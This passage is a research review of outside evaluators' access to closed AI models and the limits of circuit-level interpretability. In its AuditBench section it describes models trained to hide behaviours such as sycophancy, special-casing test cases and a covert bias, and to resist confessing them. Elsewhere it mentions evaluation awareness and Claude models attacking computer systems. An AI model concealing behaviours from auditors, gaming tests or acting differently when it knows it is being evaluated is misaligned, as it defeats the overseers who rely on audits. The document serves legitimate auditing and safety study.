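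The security concerns are serious, but some circuit experiments raise them more than others. An outsider could reconstruct an MLP's weights from complete recordings of its activations, while an experiment that measures the change in log-odds after one patch requires the company to release only a single number. The main proposals for safer access therefore keep the model, and most of the data, under the company's control.

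### Working on site

The most flexible option is to bring evaluators to the company. A typical arrangement would work like this:

1. The evaluators sign a confidentiality agreement and pass security checks.
2. They work on the company's machines, in a secure environment that contains the model.
3. They run their experiments there, with whatever software the company's own researchers use.
4. The company checks the results for sensitive details before they leave the building.

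Casper and colleagues compare outside access to the internals of closed models with nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team.

Researchers working on-site could in principle run any circuit experiment, but limited time and computing power would rule out some of them. Training a transcoder for a large model takes so much of both that visitors would probably have to use the company's trained features, and they would miss anything those features fail to capture. They also couldn't take the activations home, so a mistake they noticed after leaving would be hard to investigate.

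### Running approved experiments remotely

Remote access lets evaluators work from elsewhere while the model stays on the company's servers, much as NDIF does for open models. Casper and colleagues describe a version that starts with a mock model:

1. The company gives the evaluators a mock model and mock data, with complete access to both.
2. The evaluators write and debug their experiment on the mock model.
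3. They submit the code, which the company can inspect for anything that would leak weights.
4. The company runs the code on the real model and returns the permitted results.

Developing code on a mock model and then running it on the real one suits experiments that researchers can plan in advance, such as patching every head on a fixed set of prompts and returning the log-odds. The code has to search for the important heads in the real model, because a head that matters in the mock model may do nothing in the real one.

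Exploratory work would suffer most from approval delays. Wang and colleagues traced the John and Mary circuit back from the logits in four main rounds, each depending on the previous round's results. If each round took a working week to approve, the approvals alone would use up all 20 business days in the Code's guideline.

Limits on what the server returns would also block some methods. Evaluators couldn't read weights directly, or export the huge numbers of activations needed to train transcoders on their own machines. The server could do this work and return only summaries, but someone would have to approve those too. The company also learns from the approval process what the evaluators are looking for. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know about a test in advance can change the model's behaviour on it without fixing the underlying flaw.

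A commenter discussing the 2026 forum post *Model access for third-parties* expected remote access to get cheaper. The commenter argued that as AI companies grow, they will want systems that are safe even if an employee is untrustworthy, and that the same systems could serve outsiders.

### Secure hardware with a fixed interface

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. It could let a company and its evaluators work together without fully trusting each other:

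1. They agree on a program with a fixed list of activations it can record or change, and of results it can return.
2. The company loads the encrypted weights, and the evaluators load their prompts.
3. The enclave runs the program and certifies which program and weights it used.
4. The evaluators receive only the results on the list.

The evaluators never see the weights, and the company never sees the prompts. If the company has committed to a digital fingerprint of its deployed model's weights, the certificate could also show that the tested model is the deployed one. According to Charnock and colleagues, such tools still need to become more efficient for large computations, and enclaves require all parties to be online at once.

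If the list of permitted operations let evaluators read and change only the residual stream between layers, they could run probes, add steering vectors and patch the stream. They couldn't separate one head's output from another's, record an attention pattern or change only a name mover head's queries, so they couldn't have found most of the John and Mary circuit. Without a backward pass, they also couldn't use attribution patching or build attribution graphs. A new architecture might need a new list, because one designed for ordinary MLPs would omit the router's choices in a mixture-of-experts model.

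Apollo Research's proposal for "steerable endpoints" is narrower still. If a company suppresses evaluation awareness in its own tests, outside evaluators would get a version of the model with the same suppression applied. They could then see whether the model behaves worse when it no longer recognises a test, but they couldn't check whether the company had chosen the right direction to suppress, or trace what that direction affects.

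### METR's access to Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has recently worked with Anthropic under two very different arrangements. Under one, in October 2026, it reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Casper and colleagues call this kind of access "outside-the-box". Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

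Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were less convinced by the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have realised. Access to documents can therefore change an evaluator's conclusions even without access to the model.

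Document review can't replace experiments, though. Anthropic's argument depends partly on its own assessment of whether the models were aligned, and one limitation listed in its report is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. Reviewers working only from the document couldn't measure that awareness, repeat Anthropic's internal tests or look for a mechanism those tests had missed. Jurkovic and colleagues weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher level of risk.

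Five days before METR published this review, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". The new terms didn't apply to the review, which METR had agreed to earlier. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees now have company equipment and a workspace at Anthropic. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto, but Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive details.

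Those redactions can be extensive. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which it called a high-access assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

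Access affected what METR could conclude. Anthropic gave METR the private report and extensive other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

These assessments didn't involve tracing circuits. If METR did trace one in a Claude model, similar redactions could remove the head numbers, feature descriptions and activations that another researcher would need to repeat the work. Readers would have an account of the circuit from an independent team instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement, but they still couldn't test it. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, says evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

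## What remains uncertain with complete access

People who argue for giving outside evaluators deeper access assume the evaluators will find more with it. Researchers can test whether access helps reveal what a model does by giving the same investigator different tools and counting how often it succeeds. It is harder to determine how a model does something, even for a researcher who can read and change every value in a tiny network.

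### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to hide a behaviour, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. There are 14 behaviours, with four versions of the model for each. Two learned the behaviour from chat transcripts that demonstrate it, and two from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the model had shown it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, by one of two methods. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to imitate answers that reveal nothing, and KTO also penalised confessions.

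The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and set the model's system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any was right. Each configuration had 16 runs per model, or 896 in total.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without reading any activations. It used a second language model to write many text fragments, had the target model continue them without the usual chat format, and showed the agent all the results. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. One had the target write the user's next message, and the other chose the first words of the target's reply. All three need control over the exact text the target model continues, which an ordinary chat window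 doesn't give.

Five other tools read or changed activations. A sparse autoencoder and the logit lens read layer 50, and an "activation oracle", a language model trained to describe activations in words, read layer 40. Two steering tools added a vector at layer 40 to make the model more honest or more likely to confess. Their average effect depended on the target's training:

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change from adding a white-box tool |
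|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised fine-tuning | +6.7 points |
| Transcripts | Supervised fine-tuning | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 points |

The activation oracle and the confession vector were the strongest of the five methods. The sparse autoencoder and the logit lens helped little on any type of model, and the honesty vector lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%.

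Black-box tools did poorly on the hardest models too. When KTO followed transcript training, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. The winning tool's average also depends heavily on how the benchmark was built. Text completion found the behaviour more than 80% of the time in models trained on documents, as you'd expect if those models tend to reproduce their training documents, but it helped much less with the others.

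White-box tools did help in some cases. One model had a hidden bias against AI regulation. In the document-trained versions with the weaker secrecy training, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With the sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance, it succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 with the activation oracle and in 15 with each of two black-box tools.

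No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic researchers. The tool that generated user messages succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The tools that read activations used 50 generic prompts, which may never have triggered this behaviour. If so, even complete recordings would have contained little sign of it.

### Evidence the agent did not use

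Before the full experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues used a smaller set of models to check whether each tool's output contained clues about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the problem was that the agent ignored its tools. It never used the simple version of text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. At other times, a tool misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them.

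A real clue doesn't always lead to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent made the same kind of mistake with black-box evidence. It concluded that a model was flattering the user after reading summaries of conversations in which the model grew more and more enthusiastic.

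AuditBench measures the discovery of behaviours, not circuits. The agent could succeed without tracing a connection, showing which heads produced an answer, or knowing anything else about the mechanism. A researcher with an accurate circuit for one prompt could still fail because the hidden behaviour appears only on other prompts. The results therefore don't show that circuit analysis can do without activations, but they are evidence against the idea that an auditor with activations will usually beat one without them.

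Better white-box tools could change the result. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. On a separate benchmark for auditing a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool beat the baselines and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. That is encouraging, but the benchmark covers only one model, compared with AuditBench's 56. The training also rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their case studies with other methods.

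Earlier evidence also supports deeper access. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing exercise in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. They also cite work in which an agent compared activations from before and after fine-tuning, and identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than prompting did. An auditor would need the model from before fine-tuning to make this comparison.

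But AuditBench may also overstate how well white-box tools work. Narrow fine-tuning of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, whereas a behaviour that emerges from ordinary training could be more spread out. Sheshadri and colleagues say the gap may narrow as agents become more capable, so the experiment is worth repeating with a stronger agent than Haiku 4.5.

### Many circuits in one small network

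Even if a researcher has complete access and finds a circuit that passes every test, another circuit in the same network might pass them too. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data allow only one set of parameter values. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable in a similar sense.

They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, including

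$$a \oplus b = (a \lor b) \land \lnot (a \land b) = (a \land \lnot b) \lor (\lnot a \land b)$$

The first version checks for "either, but not both". The second checks for "a without b, or b without a".

Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit in the network by deleting everything outside it and checking whether it still gave the right answers. They found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate. If a neuron's values on the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0, 1, 1 and 2, a cut-off of 0.5 makes it an OR gate and a cut-off of 1.5 makes it an AND gate. The next layer rules out some readings, because its values must follow from the gates before it. An average of 536 consistent readings per circuit remained, or about 45,500 in total.

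Interventions didn't settle which algorithm the network used. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that could be carrying out their steps. A set of neurons passed only if it responded to patching exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 ways of matching the algorithms to the network, and both algorithms had perfect matches.

In further experiments on logic gates, the problem grew with the size of the network:

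| Neurons per hidden layer | Median explanations, starting from circuits | Median explanations, starting from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

None of these networks had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2% did by the second. The counts in the first column are too low because the researchers had to skip the denser circuits.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits. The earlier layers were too large to search, but if they contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

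Some of this is probably redundancy, where a circuit is faithful but incomplete, and a completeness test would help. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria of this sort that require researchers to justify leaving a component out. But a completeness test alone can't distinguish between two interpretations of the same circuit, and preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one in their experiments.

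A more basic objection is that explanations don't have to be unique. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of detail, and that at one extreme every circuit is a perfect but useless interpretation of itself. A coarse and a fine description of the same mechanism therefore needn't conflict, but Méloux and colleagues tried to exclude such cases. They counted explanations as conflicting only if they had the same goal and the same method of simplification but proposed different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places.

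Researchers could also accept several explanations, as long as each one predicts the model's behaviour or helps people control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Accepting several explanations seems reasonable for steering a model on familiar inputs, but less so for supporting a safety claim about new ones. Two explanations that give the same predictions on every test prompt can still give different predictions on other prompts, and a monitor built on the wrong explanation could miss the behaviour it was meant to catch.

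It is unclear how far the result applies to language models. XOR has only four basic inputs, so the tests have few cases with which to tell explanations apart. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell until there were four gates and then levelled off. Language models perform far more than four tasks, which might mean fewer alternative explanations. But they are also much larger, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

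The strongest support for a circuit explanation currently comes from combining several kinds of evidence, as Nanda and colleagues did for their account of modular addition. A faithfulness score alone is weaker evidence, partly because backup components and the choice of output measure can change the score.

### Effects through a dormant pathway

A patch can also create the effect it seems to discover. This can happen when researchers replace only part of an activation, the part along a chosen direction $v$ of length 1:

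$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + v\,\big(v \cdot (h' - h)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the activation on the original input and $h'$ is the activation on another input. Using a direction is appealing because it may represent just one of the many concepts in the whole vector, such as which name comes first. Researchers often use gradient descent to find a direction $v$ that changes the output in the intended way.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates the danger with a network of three hidden neurons. In a version with simple numbers, an input $x$ gives

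$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad \text{output} = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The network copies its input to its output through the third neuron. The first neuron varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero.

Now take an input of 1, where $h$ is (1, 0, 1), and patch in the value from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between the first two neurons:

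$$v = \left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}},\; \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}},\; 0\right), \qquad h \;\rightarrow\; (3,\; 2,\; 1), \qquad \text{output} = 2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$$

The output changes from 1 to 5 because the patch uses the variation in the disconnected neuron to switch on the dormant one. This makes the direction appear to carry the input, but replacing both neurons completely would give (5, 0, 1) and leave the output at 1.

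Real models have many dimensions where this can happen. In GPT-2 small, each MLP projects 3,072 hidden activations down to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on the MLP's output. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), the 2023 study found a misleading MLP direction on the John and Mary task. Patching that direction lowered the log-odds by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP changed them by 8%.

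One check is to remove the disconnected part of the direction and patch again. If most of the effect remains, the direction is probably genuine. In the small network, the effect vanishes because only the second neuron is left, and it is zero on both inputs. Another check is to compare how much the two parts vary across ordinary inputs, because a dormant part hardly varies. Separating the parts requires the weights, so someone who can only record and patch activations could easily be misled.

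If patching one direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation at the same place, that is a warning sign that the direction may not be genuine, but it isn't proof. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that the direction the 2023 study accepted as genuine also had a larger effect. The size of the edit isn't a reliable guide either, because a patch along one direction is never larger than the full difference between the two activations.

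Wu and colleagues objected in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. Méloux and colleagues summarise one of their arguments as saying that an explanation found this way still lets researchers predict and control the model's behaviour, which may be all they need. This is a good argument for using the direction to control the model, but it doesn't support a claim about the circuit, because such a claim is about how the model computes its output when nobody is patching it.

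### Two teams with complete access change course

Anthropic's interpretability team can read and change anything in Claude, but a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to achieve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that the team has moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic research on how models think and generalise.

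Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only its text could miss more. Claude models have also attacked real computer systems, and Anthropic needs to explain why. The explanation often depends on what the model was "thinking" or which part of its context influenced it, and a partial answer to either can be useful without a full circuit.

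Lindsey argues that if text alone reveals less, improving and deploying white-box monitoring, which inspects activations directly, becomes more urgent. The team doesn't yet consider these methods reliable enough to be the main safeguard, but they can help find problems that black-box monitoring misses. An alarm from a white-box monitor is therefore a good reason to investigate, though the lack of one is only weak evidence that the model is behaving well.

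A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress with experiments. These decisions are good evidence that access is not the main obstacle, since both teams had weights, activations and gradients, and Anthropic's attribution graphs still contained error nodes that nobody could interpret. The decisions don't show that full explanations are impossible, because both teams also had more urgent work to do.

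Some researchers think this pessimism is premature. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata blames much of it on InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata found that ordinary improvements to the architecture made 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. He extends this optimism to language models as a working hypothesis.

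Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, provide some support from language models. They looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" in prompts as different as one about the author of the fourth Gospel and one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. If that holds widely, researchers may have less need for learned features, which introduce errors. They would still have to work out which neurons matter together, because making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons.
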